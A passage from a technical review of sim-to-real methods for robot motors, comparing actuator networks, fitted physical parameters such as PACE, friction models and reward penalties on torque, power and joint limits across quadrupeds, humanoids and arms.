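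| Supervised actuator network | The 2019 method, with torque labels from motor current | Promising in simulation, transferred less well |
| UAN | Learned corrections | Longest throw, smallest difference from simulation |

Fey and colleagues give the distances only as a bar chart, without the numbers. Its axes for real distance and for the difference from simulation both stop at 2 m. They also don't say how many throws or training runs each average includes, so it is hard to tell whether the smaller differences are meaningful. The main result doesn't depend on small differences. Three of the six policies were unstable on the real arm, and all three had trained without any recordings of it.

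The supervised network's training labels are a likelier explanation for its weaker throws than its growing errors in a long simulation. The labels leave out the friction and hysteresis of the harmonic drives, and missing friction would make simulated throws look better than real ones. When the researchers replayed five minutes of recorded commands in the simulator, the network's errors grew without limit, while UAN stayed accurate. This probably doesn't explain the weaker throws, because the replay had no feedback to correct drift and a throw takes only seconds. On a five-second recording of a throw, the network's error stayed within bounds.

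This experiment is a fair test of what most people could do on this arm with the 2019 method, but not of that method with a torque sensor. A network trained on torques measured after the gearbox might have matched or beaten UAN.

The paper also doesn't specify whether all six arm-only policies trained with the same penalties. Its appendix lists a single set of penalties that applies to every task, which includes penalties for mechanical power, abrupt commands and closeness to joint limits. The six policies probably shared it, since nothing suggests that the researchers tuned the reward separately for each simulator.

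Even then, we would learn little about strong penalties from the comparison. The throwing reward gives 20 points for each m/s of the ball's forward speed and the same for its upward speed, while the power penalty is 0.0001 points per watt. A ball moving forward at 5 m/s adds 100 points at each step, while a kilowatt of power subtracts 0.1 points. If the arm-only policies used this reward, the default policy failed with almost no penalty on power. A larger penalty might have kept it stable, though it would probably have shortened the throw.

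With the arm back on the quadruped and the legs adding to the throw, the robot threw a 100 g ball about 20 m, slightly further than in simulation. Fey and colleagues suggest that the simulated contact between the ball and its bucket was inaccurate. The robot also lifted a 10 lb dumbbell over its body, although the arm couldn't raise even a 5 lb one by moving straight to the target position. The researchers didn't test any other motor model on these tasks.

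### Five networks that can disagree

Schneider and colleagues also learn from joint angles, but without reinforcement learning. Their Generalized Actuator Network (GenAN) predicts a torque, a simulator of the arm converts it into a joint position, and the training program calculates how changing each network weight would reduce the position error.

Their robot, PAMY2, is an arm with four joints, each moved by a pair of air-driven artificial muscles that pull on tendons. The muscles show hysteresis, and friction along the tendons changes with the arm's posture. The network was much more accurate than an analytical model with 37 fitted parameters. It was also much more accurate than UAN, even after Schneider and colleagues had tried 200 combinations of settings for UAN. But they had to change UAN to predict the whole torque, because it normally corrects a commanded torque and muscles don't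 have one. The result therefore shows a limit on where UAN applies, but isn't evidence that UAN works poorly on ordinary motors.

One way to train an actuator model on recorded positions is to calculate the torque that must have caused each movement and use it as a label. Another is to compare predicted positions directly with the recorded ones. Direct comparison gave 6% less error than torque labels over a single step and 32% less over a full second. In an arm with several joints, torque errors of the same size can cancel out or reinforce one another, and training on torque labels does not distinguish between these cases.

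To defend against exploitation, Schneider and colleagues trained five networks from different random starting points, with the data in a different order for each. During policy training, the simulator picks one of the five at random at every step, so a policy can't rely on one network's quirks. The reward also includes a penalty equal to the spread of the five predictions. This discourages the policy from entering states where the networks disagree, which is a sign that the recordings didn't determine the right prediction.

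They tested the parts of this method on a real table tennis task, with 100 balls for each version:

| Version | Returned | Too long | Too short | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 96 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Single network instead of five | 83 | 0 | 17 | 0 |
| No penalty for disagreement | 82 | 1 | 12 | 5 |
| Calculated torques as labels | 75 | 0 | 13 | 12 |
| Weaker penalty on changes in command | 54 | 16 | 8 | 22 |

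Schneider and colleagues came closest to documenting a policy harmed by an actuator network's errors. When they cut the penalty weight on changes in command from 1,250 to 250, the policy became jittery. The network's training recordings contained mostly smooth movements, so the jitter took the network outside its data, and the success rate fell from 96% to 54%. Performance also fell on the other two tasks, reaching for a position and catching a ball in a cup.

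That doesn't prove exploitation. The policy may have become jittery because jitter was now penalized less, without gaining any reward from the network's errors. The failures also went in every direction, which suggests a general loss of accuracy more than a simulated arm that was too strong. There is more reason to suspect exploitation in the versions with a single network or no disagreement penalty. Nearly all of their inaccurate returns were too short, as one would expect if the simulated arm hit the ball harder than the real one could. But removing these defenses had mixed effects on the other two tasks, and the confidence intervals cover variation between trials, not between training runs.

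Whichever explanation is right, the penalty kept the policy in the region where the network was accurate, and the arm failed about half the time when the penalty was too light. A designer who switches to an actuator network and then removes the penalties, believing the simulator is now realistic, could see similar failures.

Five networks can also agree on a wrong prediction, because they all learn from the same recordings. PAMY2's tendons stretch and its 3D-printed parts deform slightly, so its behavior drifts away from the recordings. Schneider and colleagues therefore have to collect new data and retrain at regular intervals. ANYmal, by contrast, kept working for months with its original network. Heavy loads and contact with objects could cause a similar mismatch, although the policy that caught a ball in a cup worked with a 54 g ball that was absent from the recordings.

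### Should the recordings come from the policy?

Fey and colleagues chose artificial signals to cover as many states as possible. *Contact-UAN* instead records a policy at work, so that the data covers the states that matter for the task. The data comes from 6.5 minutes of a Unitree G1 humanoid walking under varied commands. On recordings of running that the network hadn't been trained on, the error in torque use fell by 69.2%. During policy training, the researchers switch off randomization of the robot itself and vary only the terrain, ground friction and pushes. They reason that high-scoring movements must now be feasible for the corrected motors. This is true only where the correction is right. Because the model is fixed, its errors stay the same throughout training, and the policy can learn to exploit them.

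Dao and Fern also record the policy, and they say they don't want a simulator that is accurate everywhere. Their correction networks have hidden layers of only eight and four units, and add a torque to the output of the PD law at each joint. They measure the error in an unusual way. A legged robot that starts a few millimetres out of place soon ends up somewhere very different, so comparing a real and a simulated walk moment by moment means little without motion-capture cameras to keep resetting the simulator.

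Dao and Fern compare distributions and ignore the timing. For each joint, they sort the speeds recorded on the robot, sort an equal number from the simulator, and pair them in order. If the real speeds were 1, 2 and 3 rad/s and the simulated ones 1, 2 and 6, the average difference would be 1 rad/s. They do the same for joint positions and the policy's commands. A search program then adjusts the networks to reduce the total difference.

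They tested the method on a Unitree Go2 quadruped with a spring tied to one hind leg, using 64 walks of four seconds each. When the original policy was told to walk forward at 1 m/s for four seconds, it missed the expected end point by 2 m. After fine-tuning in the corrected simulator, it missed by 0.18 m in the direction of travel. In a second test, the Go2 walked on its hind legs with no spring attached, and the worst forward drift during sideways walking fell from 1.2 m to 0.2 m. A few small errors grew slightly. The researchers measured all these distances by hand, to within about 5 cm.

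During data collection, the robot with the spring couldn't walk sideways at 1 m/s. With the fine-tuned policy it could, and it finished about a quarter of a metre from its target, turned by 22 degrees. Dao and Fern conclude that the model generalizes beyond the data, since it was trained only on slower walks. This is encouraging, but a spring is a favorable case because its torque depends mainly on joint angle, and slow walking may already cover most of the angles that fast walking needs. A torque-speed limit would be a harder test, because it wouldn't show up in data from slow walks.

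The method works only if the recorded policy already works fairly well. It failed on Digit, a humanoid robot. Under its original policy, Digit fell whenever it received a command to walk backward, so the recordings contained no valid backward walking. The search found no correction that reproduced the falls, and Digit fell in the same way under the policies fine-tuned afterward. Dao and Fern say that adding the falls to the data wouldn't have solved the problem, because every fall is different and many different simulator errors can make the simulated robot fall.

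Their simulated tests also suggest that a network isn't always the best choice. When the target simulator differed only in friction and armature, fitting six friction and armature values brought the policy close to the performance of one trained directly in the target. The correction networks gave no benefit even at their best, because the search had far more parameters to adjust and tended to get stuck. When the target had a spring at one joint, the networks improved the policy, while fitting friction and armature made it much worse.

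## Can a few fitted motor parameters replace the network?

Fitting a few physical values worked for Dao and Fern when only friction and armature were wrong, and Bjelonic and colleagues apply the same approach to whole robots. Their method, PACE (Precise Adaptation through Continuous Evolution), describes a quadruped's twelve joints with 49 parameters, compared with roughly 2,400 in the 2019 actuator network. PACE needs joint encoders but no torque sensors.

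For a robot with n joints, PACE fits 4n + 1 numbers. Each joint has its own:

- inertia, mostly that of the spinning rotor as it appears at the joint
- damping, a resistance that grows with speed
- friction, a resistance of constant size
- offset, the error in the joint's measured zero angle

The remaining number is a delay that all the joints share. A single joint then obeys

inertia × acceleration + damping × speed = limit[ P × (target − angle + offset) − D × speed + compensation ] + friction torque

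The target is the one the policy sent one delay ago. Compensation stands for corrections that the drive's firmware adds, and the limit caps the torque at what the motor can deliver. The limit isn't fitted. For Tytan's hip, Bjelonic and colleagues calculate it from the maximum torque and the back-EMF.

On ANYmal, the fitted damping is about 5 Nm·s/rad, so a joint turning at 4 rad/s loses 20 Nm of torque to it, nearly a quarter of the joint's 89 Nm maximum. The D term of the control law subtracts only 2.4 Nm at that speed. Without the fitted damping, simulated legs swing far too freely. The damping also explains why ANYmal's 7.5 ms delay doesn't make the real joints oscillate, since the delay cancels at most about 0.64 Nm·s/rad of it.

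### Twenty seconds in the air

To collect data, the researchers hang the robot up with its body fixed and its legs free. Every joint follows a sine wave whose frequency rises from 0.1 Hz to 2 Hz on ANYmal, 8 Hz on Tytan and 10 Hz on Minimal, a small, largely 3D-printed quadruped. The legs move symmetrically so that their forces on the body cancel.

The legs stay off the ground because the encoders can't measure contact forces. A standing robot's joints also have to move its body, which adds 10 to 100 times the inertia of the leg and motor. This extra inertia would hide the quantities that PACE fits.

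About 20 seconds of recorded joint angles was enough for ANYmal. An evolutionary search algorithm called CMA-ES then looks for the best parameters:

1. Draw 4,096 sets of parameters from a bell-shaped distribution.
2. Give each set its own simulated robot, and replay the recorded targets on all of them in parallel.
3. Score each set by the average squared difference between simulated and recorded joint angles.
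4. Move and reshape the distribution toward the sets that scored best, and repeat.

The search takes 10 to 24 hours on one graphics card. Like UAN's training, it scores whole replays, so a parameter set that lets errors build up scores poorly.

### Why not fit the gains too?

The P and D gains stay fixed at their known values because joint angles alone can't determine them. Suppose a joint at rest has an inertia of 0.1 kg·m², a position gain of 85 Nm/rad and an error of 0.1 rad. Ignoring friction, it accelerates at 8.5 / 0.1 = 85 rad/s². With twice the gain and twice the inertia, it still accelerates at 17 / 0.2 = 85 rad/s². If damping, friction and the D gain also double, the whole movement is identical, so the search can't distinguish between the two sets of parameters.

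Fixing the gains solves this only if the motor delivers the torque computed from them. Suppose it delivers 10% less because its torque per ampere is lower than the data sheet value. Bjelonic and colleagues note that the fitted inertia and damping absorb such an error. Both would come out about 11% too high, and the simulated leg would still move correctly in the air. On the ground, though, the load is mostly the robot's body, whose mass comes from the design files and doesn't scale with the fit. The simulated motor would then be too strong for the load, an error that a policy could exploit. The weight of the hanging legs should reveal some of the discrepancy, but they weigh much less than the body.

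Fitted motor parameters can also absorb errors in the robot's design files. In tests of a single Tytan motor with known weights attached, PACE recovered the inertia to within 2% for the bare rotor and 15% with a mass on a lever. On the whole robot, it estimated one hip joint's inertia at 0.106 kg·m², about four times the expected value. Much of the excess probably came from the thigh, whose inertia was 0.023 kg·m² in the design files but 0.079 ± 0.032 kg·m² when measured by swinging the real thigh like a pendulum. The fitted "motor" inertia therefore also corrects for the error in the thigh's inertia, which is useful for walking but means that the fitted value is not purely a physical property of the motor.

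### Three policies on ANYmal

Bjelonic and colleagues compared PACE with the vendor's LSTM actuator network and with a simulator that had no actuator model, only the robot's description file. They trained a walking policy with each of the three, using the same reward and training environment. They varied pushes, terrain and ground friction but didn't randomize the robot's dynamics.

| Motor model | Replay with the legs in the air | Forward walking at a commanded 1 m/s |
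|---|---|---|
| None | Diverged from the recording | Failed after about 3 s and needed a crane to catch it |
| Vendor's actuator network | Similar motion, with an offset of about 5° at one hip joint | About 0.85 m/s |
| PACE | Closest match | About 0.85 m/s |

The policy without a motor model could turn on the spot at 2 rad/s, but it was also unreliable when walking sideways.

With the legs hanging in the air, PACE matched the robot better than the network did. At a gain of 85 Nm/rad, a 5° offset produces a steady 7.4 Nm. PACE fitted an offset of only 1.3° for the same joint, so a badly calibrated zero angle would explain about a quarter of the network's error. The rest may come from the network's training data. A hanging leg carries little load, and if the vendor recorded mostly walking, the network had few examples of that state. PACE was fitted to this kind of motion, which gave it an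 advantage in this test.

The walking test favored neither model. Both policies walked 15% slower than commanded, but this may not be an error in the motor models, because the reward penalizes energy use and a slightly slower walk uses less energy. The researchers trained only one policy for each model and don't report the number of trials, so the test could have missed a modest difference between the network and PACE, though the failure without any model is much clearer.

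Hwangbo and colleagues' hand-tuned analytical model failed in 2019, but PACE succeeded with simpler equations on a later ANYmal that still has series elastic actuators. Equations can evidently be good enough for this type of joint. PACE may have succeeded because it fits its parameters automatically to data from the whole robot, though the robot, the controller gains and the reward had also changed.

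Evidence from other robots is mixed. The group has used PACE on more than ten other robots, from Sony's robot dog AIBO to a humanoid. In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another group followed the method for a UR7e industrial arm, fitting friction, armature and delay, and brought the joint error below 2 degrees. On Fey and colleagues' throwing arm, however, fitting friction, damping and armature gave worse transfer than UAN's learned corrections. That fit left out the delay and offset that PACE includes, but the result suggests that fitted parameters may not be enough for fast movements with harmonic drives.

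### Does a good motor model shorten the reward?

Many walking policies train on rewards with more than ten hand-tuned terms. Bjelonic and colleagues argue that some of this complexity compensates for modelling errors. A policy shakes or stumbles on the robot, an engineer adds or adjusts a penalty, and the cycle repeats until the robot walks. With fitted dynamics, they say, four terms are enough:

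- a reward for matching the commanded speed and turning rate
- a penalty for energy, calculated from the motors' electrical and mechanical losses
- a penalty for collisions and for hitting joint limits
- a penalty for the speed of a foot as it lands

In the ANYmal test, a reward with four terms worked with a good motor model, whether PACE or a network, and failed without one. The researchers never tried a longer reward in the unfitted simulator, so we don't know whether it would have fixed the failure. They also never tried a longer reward with fitted dynamics, so we don't know whether the extra terms would have been useless, harmful or slightly helpful there.

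The closest evidence on the missing combination is the 2019 policy that trained with an ideal motor and fell despite its effort penalties. It supports the claim only weakly, because the claim is about tuning and Hwangbo and colleagues don't report retuning those penalties. A proper test would give engineers the unfitted simulator and as many hardware trials as they normally use to tune a reward with many terms.

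Three of the four reward terms are penalties. At 1 m/s, the energy term subtracts 2% of the highest possible tracking reward for every 100 W, a far larger penalty than in the throwing reward of Fey and colleagues.

The controller also now provides some of the protection that used to come from the reward. When a joint nears its end stop and the policy commands a target beyond it, the controller pulls the target back, and at the stop itself the P term no longer pushes toward the limit. The same rule applies in simulation and on the robot, so the policy can't gain anything by pushing against the stop, and the designer can rely less on a joint-limit penalty.

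A fitted model doesn't always lead to a reward with few terms, either. Lee and colleagues fitted an actuator model to their hydraulic quadruped and still used 18 reward terms, including penalties on torque, joint speed, joint acceleration and abrupt commands. Some of these terms may have been unnecessary, but nobody has reported removing them one at a time.

### Twenty seconds of data from a hydraulic robot

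The hydraulic robot gives a direct comparison between equations and networks trained on the same data. One pump supplies all 24 of its cylinders. Lee and colleagues started from the physics of a single cylinder and simplified it until only four coefficients remained. In each time step of 1 ms:

new torque = a × position error + (1 − b) × current torque − c × joint speed + impact correction

Here a, b and c contain three of the fitted coefficients, multiplied by the joint's sprocket radius where needed. The position error adds torque, part of the existing torque leaks away, and the fluid resists motion. The impact correction, which contains the fourth coefficient, is zero unless the current torque opposes the position error, as happens when a hard landing forces the joint the wrong way.

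The researchers fitted the coefficients to a 20-second recording of walking and trained three types of neural network on the same recording: an ordinary feedforward network (MLP) and two with memory, an LSTM and a GRU. They then compared predicted and measured torques on five walks.

| Model | Torque error at 0.4 m/s | Torque error at 1.0 m/s, four walks |
|---|---|---|
| Four-coefficient equation | 7.5 Nm | 7.9–10.8 Nm |
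| GRU | 27.4 Nm | 28.9–42.1 Nm |
| LSTM | 33.3 Nm | 35.3–51.2 Nm |
| MLP | 36.0 Nm | 38.9–57.7 Nm |

For torques above 50 Nm, the equation was off by 4 to 6% on average, and the best network by 16 to 24%.

The equation takes the current torque as an input. Lee and colleagues don't specify whether it received the measured torque at every step. If it did, it had to predict only the change over the next millisecond, and its errors could not build up as they would in a simulator. The successful policy training is better evidence, because there the model had to run on its own predictions.

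The 20 seconds of ordinary walking contained few of the hard impacts that occur when a robot falls, which helps explain why policy training broke down with the networks. A network has to learn the form of the correction from examples. In the equation, physics already fixes that form, so the data only need to include enough impacts to set one coefficient.

The networks' task also seems to have been hard to learn from so little data. Their layer sizes, 48, 64 and 12, suggest that each network predicted all twelve joints together. That makes sense when cylinders share a pump, but such a network can't pool the data from all the joints as the 2019 network did. The comparison shows that a good equation beats this kind of network on 20 seconds of data, but the result might be different with an hour of varied recordings.

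Lee and colleagues did not run a network-trained policy on the real robot. They compared the policy trained with their equation to two policies trained without an actuator model. With the policy that commanded torques directly, the robot walked at 0.4 m/s but tipped forward at higher speed, because the real torque lagged behind its target. With the other, which used stiff position control, the robot followed a command of 1.0 m/s but vibrated and barely lifted its feet. With the policy trained on the fitted equation, it walked smoothly and raised its feet as high as in simulation. So even with this very slow actuator, the robot could walk without a motor model, and the model mainly improved the quality of its gait.

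### A friction term that the simulator left out

In *Impact of Static Friction on Sim2Real in Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Sun and colleagues (2025) describe a robot whose ability to walk seems to have depended on one missing parameter, static friction. The robot, Lenovo's six-legged, 32 kg Saturn Lite, has waterproof seals that rub in its joints. They measured 0.44 Nm of static friction in a lower-leg motor, compared with 0.05 Nm in the same motor of a Unitree Go1. Removing the seals cut the friction by 70%.

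They first tried conventional randomization, which varied inertia, damping, motor strength and controller gains but did not include static friction. On the robot, the resulting policy could walk backward but fell when walking forward.

Next, they trained an actuator network on recordings of that policy walking backward, the only way it could walk. A policy trained with the network walked forward on flat ground, a little unsteadily, but couldn't climb stairs. The third policy, trained with static friction randomized from zero to 1.2 times the measured value, walked steadily and climbed stairs.

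Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the network had poor training data, so the comparison is weak evidence of how a well-trained network would perform. It does show that physical parameters are easier to obtain, since measuring friction requires only a motor on a test bench, while recording walking data requires a robot that can already walk. Hu and colleagues don't report success rates or numbers of trials.

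A friction of 0.44 Nm is only about 1% of the motor's maximum torque, but it could still make a robot fall, because balance depends on many small corrections and friction affects those most. The friction may also be higher in use, since the researchers measured the motor without a load and friction in gears can grow with the load.

They also ran all three policies in a second simulator, Webots, where the ranking changed. The policy trained without static friction did best, and the one trained with the actuator network failed. Each policy seems to have relied on motors that behave like those it trained with. A policy may therefore fail in another simulator because it adapted to real motor behavior that the simulator doesn't reproduce.

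Hu and colleagues got better results by training with a wide range of friction values, including motors with almost no friction, than by using the measured value, even though it was the most accurate. When they simulated the measured friction from the start, the policy learned to stand still, probably because friction suppressed the small random movements it would have learned from. Adding friction gradually to a trained policy caused severe jitter on the robot. UW Lab's *Sim2Real* guide, which uses PACE to fit robot arms, handles the same difficulty by training with easier dynamics first and then shifting them toward the fitted values.

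### When should a small model fail?

A physical model extrapolates by following its equation. If the damping is right at 2 rad/s, the model doubles it at 4 rad/s, which is correct as long as the real damping is proportional to speed. A network has no such rule to follow outside its training data. But when the real motor does something the equation leaves out, no setting of the physical model's parameters can reproduce it. *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation* (2026) describes this as a tradeoff of using a compact model, because engineers can inspect and test its parameters directly, but it is less able to express effects that depend on the joint's history.

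The fitted parameters may be inaccurate for motion faster than the recordings. The policy can command movements of up to 25 Hz, the top frequency in the 2019 network's recordings, but ANYmal's recordings for PACE stop at 2 Hz because of the robot's structure. Slow data leaves some parameters poorly determined. *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap in Parallel-Link Leg Mechanisms via Simulator-Side Dynamics Normalization* (2026) shows from actuator measurements that damping mainly affects slow motion and inertia affects fast motion, while the lag caused by a delay grows with frequency. A 2 ms error in the fitted delay puts a 2 Hz movement out of step by only 1.4 degrees of its cycle, which is easy to miss, but puts a 25 Hz movement out by 18 degrees.

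Bjelonic and colleagues therefore recommend covering frequencies up to at least twice the highest expected in the gait, which is about 1 Hz for their robots at walking speed. They also keep the controller gains low so that the joint's characteristic response falls within the recorded range. ANYmal later ran at about 3 m/s with a PACE-trained policy, a speed limited by its battery, so the fitted model is useful well beyond slow walking. But a policy that learns to exploit motion at 15 Hz relies on a part of the model that has not been tested against any ANYmal recording.

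PACE also has a more basic omission, compliance, because it doesn't model the spring in ANYmal's joints. Below 2 Hz the spring and the joint presumably move almost together, so fitted inertia and delay can imitate the spring's effect. Faster or more heavily loaded movements would reveal the difference, as adding a spring did in Dao and Fern's simulated test. Bjelonic and colleagues say they want to add joint and link flexibility, among other things.

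In legs with parallel linkages, one motor's acceleration can produce torque at another joint, which a separate inertia for each joint can't represent. The parallel-link study keeps the ordinary armature values and adds the coupling torques separately.

Friction is also more complicated than one constant and one damping value. *Extended Friction Models for the Physics Simulation of Servo Actuators* (2024) includes the Stribeck effect, which is extra friction at rest that fades as the joint starts to move:

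friction = K_v × |speed| + K_c + K_s × exp( −|speed / v_s|^α )

Suppose K_c is 1 Nm and K_s is 0.5 Nm. The joint needs 1.5 Nm to start moving and only slightly more than 1 Nm to keep moving slowly. In a simulator with a single friction value of 1 Nm, a policy could make gentle corrections with 1.2 Nm, which wouldn't move the real joint from rest. According to the documentation of BAM, a toolkit for fitting such models, oversimplifying friction matters most at low speed, when a joint is holding still, and when a load is about to push it backward.

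Friction can change with load, and recordings made in the air contain very little load. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Compliant Bipedal Locomotion on Torque Sensor-Less Gear-Driven Humanoid* (Masuda and Takahashi, 2022) models gears that lose a fraction of the torque passing through them, with different fractions for forward and backward motion. If the backward efficiency is 0.6, the gears absorb 4 Nm when a load pushes the joint backward with 10 Nm, but only 0.4 Nm when it pushes with 1 Nm. A friction constant fitted to a hanging leg would therefore be much too small for a leg that supports the robot. ANYmal's results suggest that this error was tolerable on that robot, but it should be worse in small robots with cheap, high-ratio gears.

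Masuda and Takahashi found that a first fit to simple motions such as squats sometimes failed on their small humanoid. A policy that had learned to balance on a tilting board in simulation might be unable to stand on flat ground. Their method then uses the failed attempts in a second search, which looks for parameters that still reproduce the squats and also give the failed policy a similar spread of total rewards in simulation as on the real robot. Comparing total rewards avoids having to match the falls moment by moment, which is difficult. Different errors can produce the same reward, so the search still needs the squat data to narrow down the parameters.

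Heat and wear change a motor after its parameters are fitted. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that temperature-dependent limits can make the same command act differently later in a task. PACE's recordings last less than a minute, so they may miss this change. Bjelonic and colleagues assume that temperature has little effect during recording, but acknowledge that temperature and aging shift the parameters. They suggest scaling inertia and damping by the same factor while the robot runs, but haven't tested this. Neither Lee and colleagues nor Hu and colleagues tested their models on worn joints. A network would have the same problem, but PACE is easier to update on a robot without torque sensors, since it needs only another 20 seconds of movement and a day or less of computing.

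## What do torque, energy and joint-limit penalties charge for?

Actuator networks and fitted parameters correct the simulated motor, while penalties change the reward. At every step, the training program calculates

reward = task reward − weight₁ × quantity₁ − weight₂ × quantity₂ − …

Most projects pick their quantities from the same short list:

| Penalty | Quantity, added up over the joints | Purpose |
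|---|---|---|
| Torque | torque² | Less force, less heat |
| Joint speed | speed² | No whipping limbs |
| Joint acceleration | acceleration² | No jerky motion |
| Action rate | (command − previous command)² | No sudden changes in the policy's output |
| Torque change | (torque − previous torque)² | No sudden changes at the motor |
| Mechanical power | torque × speed | Less energy delivered to the joints |
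| Resistive heating | torque² × a constant of the motor | Less energy lost in the coils |
| Joint limit | distance past a soft limit | No collisions with the end stops |

The torques, energies and joint positions that these penalties use all come from the simulator, so they include its errors. Isaac Lab's *Source code for isaaclab.envs.mdp.rewards*, for example, squares the torque that the simulated actuator applied. A real ANYmal joint loses about 20 Nm to damping at 4 rad/s, so its motor must supply about 20 Nm (80 W) more than a frictionless simulated motor would. A torque or power penalty computed in the frictionless simulator does not include that extra torque or power.

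### Torque and speed

Because a torque penalty squares each joint's torque, one joint at 40 Nm adds as much to it as sixteen joints at 10 Nm. The penalty therefore favors movements that spread the load and stay well below the motor's maximum.

A torque penalty doesn't account for the fact that a real motor's torque limit falls with speed. Under the straight-line rule, Tytan's hip can deliver about 132 Nm at 1 rad/s and 70 Nm at 8.4 rad/s. It can therefore meet a demand for 100 Nm only at the lower speed, but the penalty is the same at both. A speed penalty doesn't account for torque, so it penalizes a leg swinging freely through the air as much as a leg pushing hard at the same speed.

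Speed penalties also reduce the error from unmodeled friction that grows with speed. If the simulator leaves out ANYmal's damping, halving a joint's speed halves the missing torque. But constant friction matters most for small, slow movements, which torque and speed penalties both encourage.

Some penalties apply only beyond a limit. Isaac Lab has one that penalizes joint speed above a soft limit, but it counts at most 1 rad/s of excess per joint, to avoid huge penalties. A joint that is 5 rad/s over the limit therefore gets the same penalty as one that is 1 rad/s over, and slowing it to 4 rad/s over the limit doesn't reduce the penalty.

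Isaac Lab's torque-limit penalty measures the difference between the torque the control law computes and the torque the simulated actuator applies. An ideal actuator applies all of the computed torque, so the difference is always zero. The penalty can't substitute for a motor model with a torque limit, because it has no effect without one.

### Acceleration and sudden commands

A joint that swings back and forth with a peak speed of 5 rad/s has a peak acceleration of about 63 rad/s² at 2 Hz and 314 rad/s² at 10 Hz. A speed penalty is the same for both movements, but a penalty on squared acceleration is 25 times as large at 10 Hz. Squared accelerations are large, so their weights have to be tiny. *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a weight of 0.00000025 for acceleration and 0.1 for action rate.

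The action-rate penalty applies directly to the policy's commands. If a policy updates 50 times a second and swings a joint's target 0.1 rad to either side, the penalty is about 88 times as large at 10 Hz as at 1 Hz. A 7.5 ms delay shifts the 1 Hz command by 2.7 degrees of its cycle and the 10 Hz command by 27 degrees. The penalty therefore pushes the policy toward slow commands, which delay affects least.

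An action-rate penalty doesn't remove the delay, though. If a joint has little friction and its measured angle arrives late, the PD law can make the joint oscillate even while the target stays still. The penalty is zero in that case because the policy isn't changing its command.

An action-rate penalty also can't distinguish a quick, deliberate swing from jitter. Targets of 0, 0.1 and 0.2 rad contain two changes of 0.1 rad, and so do targets of 0, 0.1 and 0. mujocolab, which publishes a library of reward functions for robot training, has another term that squares the change in the change:

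command now − 2 × previous command + command before that

This is zero for the steady swing and −0.2 for the reversal, so only the reversal incurs a penalty.

All these terms square their inputs, so they penalize very small twitches only slightly. A change of 0.01 rad gets a hundredth of the penalty for a change of 0.1 rad. A policy could therefore keep making tiny corrections that a joint with static friction wouldn't follow.

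### Power and heat

A penalty on mechanical power, which is torque times speed, targets the combination of the two that a penalty on either alone misses. A braking joint has negative power because the motion drives the motor, and designers differ in how they treat negative power. *Training and Simulation of Quadrupedal Robot in Adaptive Stair Climbing and Descending* (2026) subtracts the sum of torque times speed from the reward and keeps the negative values. A joint absorbing 100 W therefore raises the reward by as much as a joint producing 100 W lowers it, as if the battery recovered all the energy. A policy can then gain reward by braking on the way downstairs.

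A motor that holds a leg still produces no mechanical power, but it still heats up. The heat is current squared times the resistance of the coil, and the current is proportional to torque:

heat = torque² × resistance / (gear ratio × motor constant)²

For Tytan's hip, Bjelonic and colleagues list a resistance of 1.04 ohms, a gear ratio of 5.6 and a motor constant (motor torque per ampere) of 0.59 Nm/A. These values give about 0.095 W of resistive heating per squared newton-metre of joint torque.

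Squared torque is therefore a good measure of heat for a single joint with a fixed gear ratio. Designers often use it to estimate energy use in general, but Bjelonic and colleagues criticize this because squared torque ignores mechanical power. For example, Tytan's hip uses about 238 W to hold 50 Nm while stationary and 738 W to deliver 50 Nm at 10 rad/s, but the squared torque is the same in both cases.

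A torque penalty can also misrepresent heat when the gear ratio changes. The ratio at Tytan's knee varies from 0.8 to 9 as the leg bends, so each squared newton-metre of knee torque produces from 1.7 W to 0.014 W of heat. A fixed penalty weight that matched the heat at one end of this range would be wrong by a factor of more than a hundred at the other.

### Joint limits

*Bridging the Gap* (2026), which trains legged robots with the soft actor-critic algorithm, gives a typical joint-limit penalty:

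weight × sum over joints of ( [angle − soft maximum]₊ + [soft minimum − angle]₊ )

The brackets with a plus sign mean that negative values count as zero. If a joint has hard stops at ±1 rad and soft limits at ±0.9 rad, the penalty is zero up to 0.9 rad in either direction and then rises linearly. How far before the stop the penalty starts depends on the settings. LeggedGym-Ex's *legged robot config* defines the soft limit as a fraction of the hard limit, with a default of 1, so by default the penalty doesn't start until the joint reaches the stop.

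A linear penalty is also small when a joint passes its limit only briefly. With a weight of 10, going 0.01 rad past the soft limit for one step adds a penalty of 0.1. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz found that their earlier policies reached joint limits for a single time step, so they added a fixed penalty of 100 for each joint at its limit. *Booster Lab* (2026), a training pipeline for humanoid robots, uses a fixed penalty of 20. A fixed penalty doesn't shrink when the violation is small, but it stays at zero until the joint reaches its limit, so the policy gets no earlier warning.

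No penalty corrects an error in a joint's measured zero angle, but a soft limit can keep that error from causing a collision. In the example above, the margin before the stop is 0.1 rad, so an offset of 0.02 rad would use up a fifth of it.

### ANYmal's penalties in 2019

Hwangbo and colleagues published the full set of weights for the policies they trained with the first actuator network. The weights apply per second of simulated time.

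| Penalty | Walking and running | Getting up after a fall |
|---|---|---|
| Torque² | 0.005 | 0.0005 |
| Joint speed² | 0.03 | 0.2, but only above 8 rad/s |
| Joint acceleration² | None | 0.0000005 |
| (Change in torque)² | 0.5 | 0.0025 |
| Joint limits | Violation ends the attempt and costs 1 point | None listed |

The rewards also included terms for slipping feet, posture and unwanted contact, among other things.

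For walking, perfect tracking of the commanded speed and turning rate earned 4 points per second. If the torques are in newton-metres, the penalty was 8 points per second for a single joint at its 40 Nm maximum and 4.3 for a joint at its 12 rad/s maximum. Hwangbo and colleagues used the same terms for the fast running policy, and its joints still reached both maximums. Peaks like these are short, and at 8 points per second, the penalty for 20 ms of full torque is only 0.16 points.

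The torque weight for getting up is ten times smaller than for walking, and the weight on torque changes is 200 times smaller. This makes sense because rolling a fallen robot over takes large, abrupt efforts. The speed penalty jumps from zero to 12.8 points per second when a joint passes 8 rad/s, compared with 1.9 under the walking weights. On the robot, joint speeds during recovery were mostly below 6 rad/s.

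A joint-limit violation during walking reduced the policy's total reward by more than the 1-point penalty, because the policy also lost any reward it could have earned in the rest of the attempt. Hwangbo and colleagues kept the penalty at 1 point and adjusted the other terms, since only the ratios between weights affect the result.

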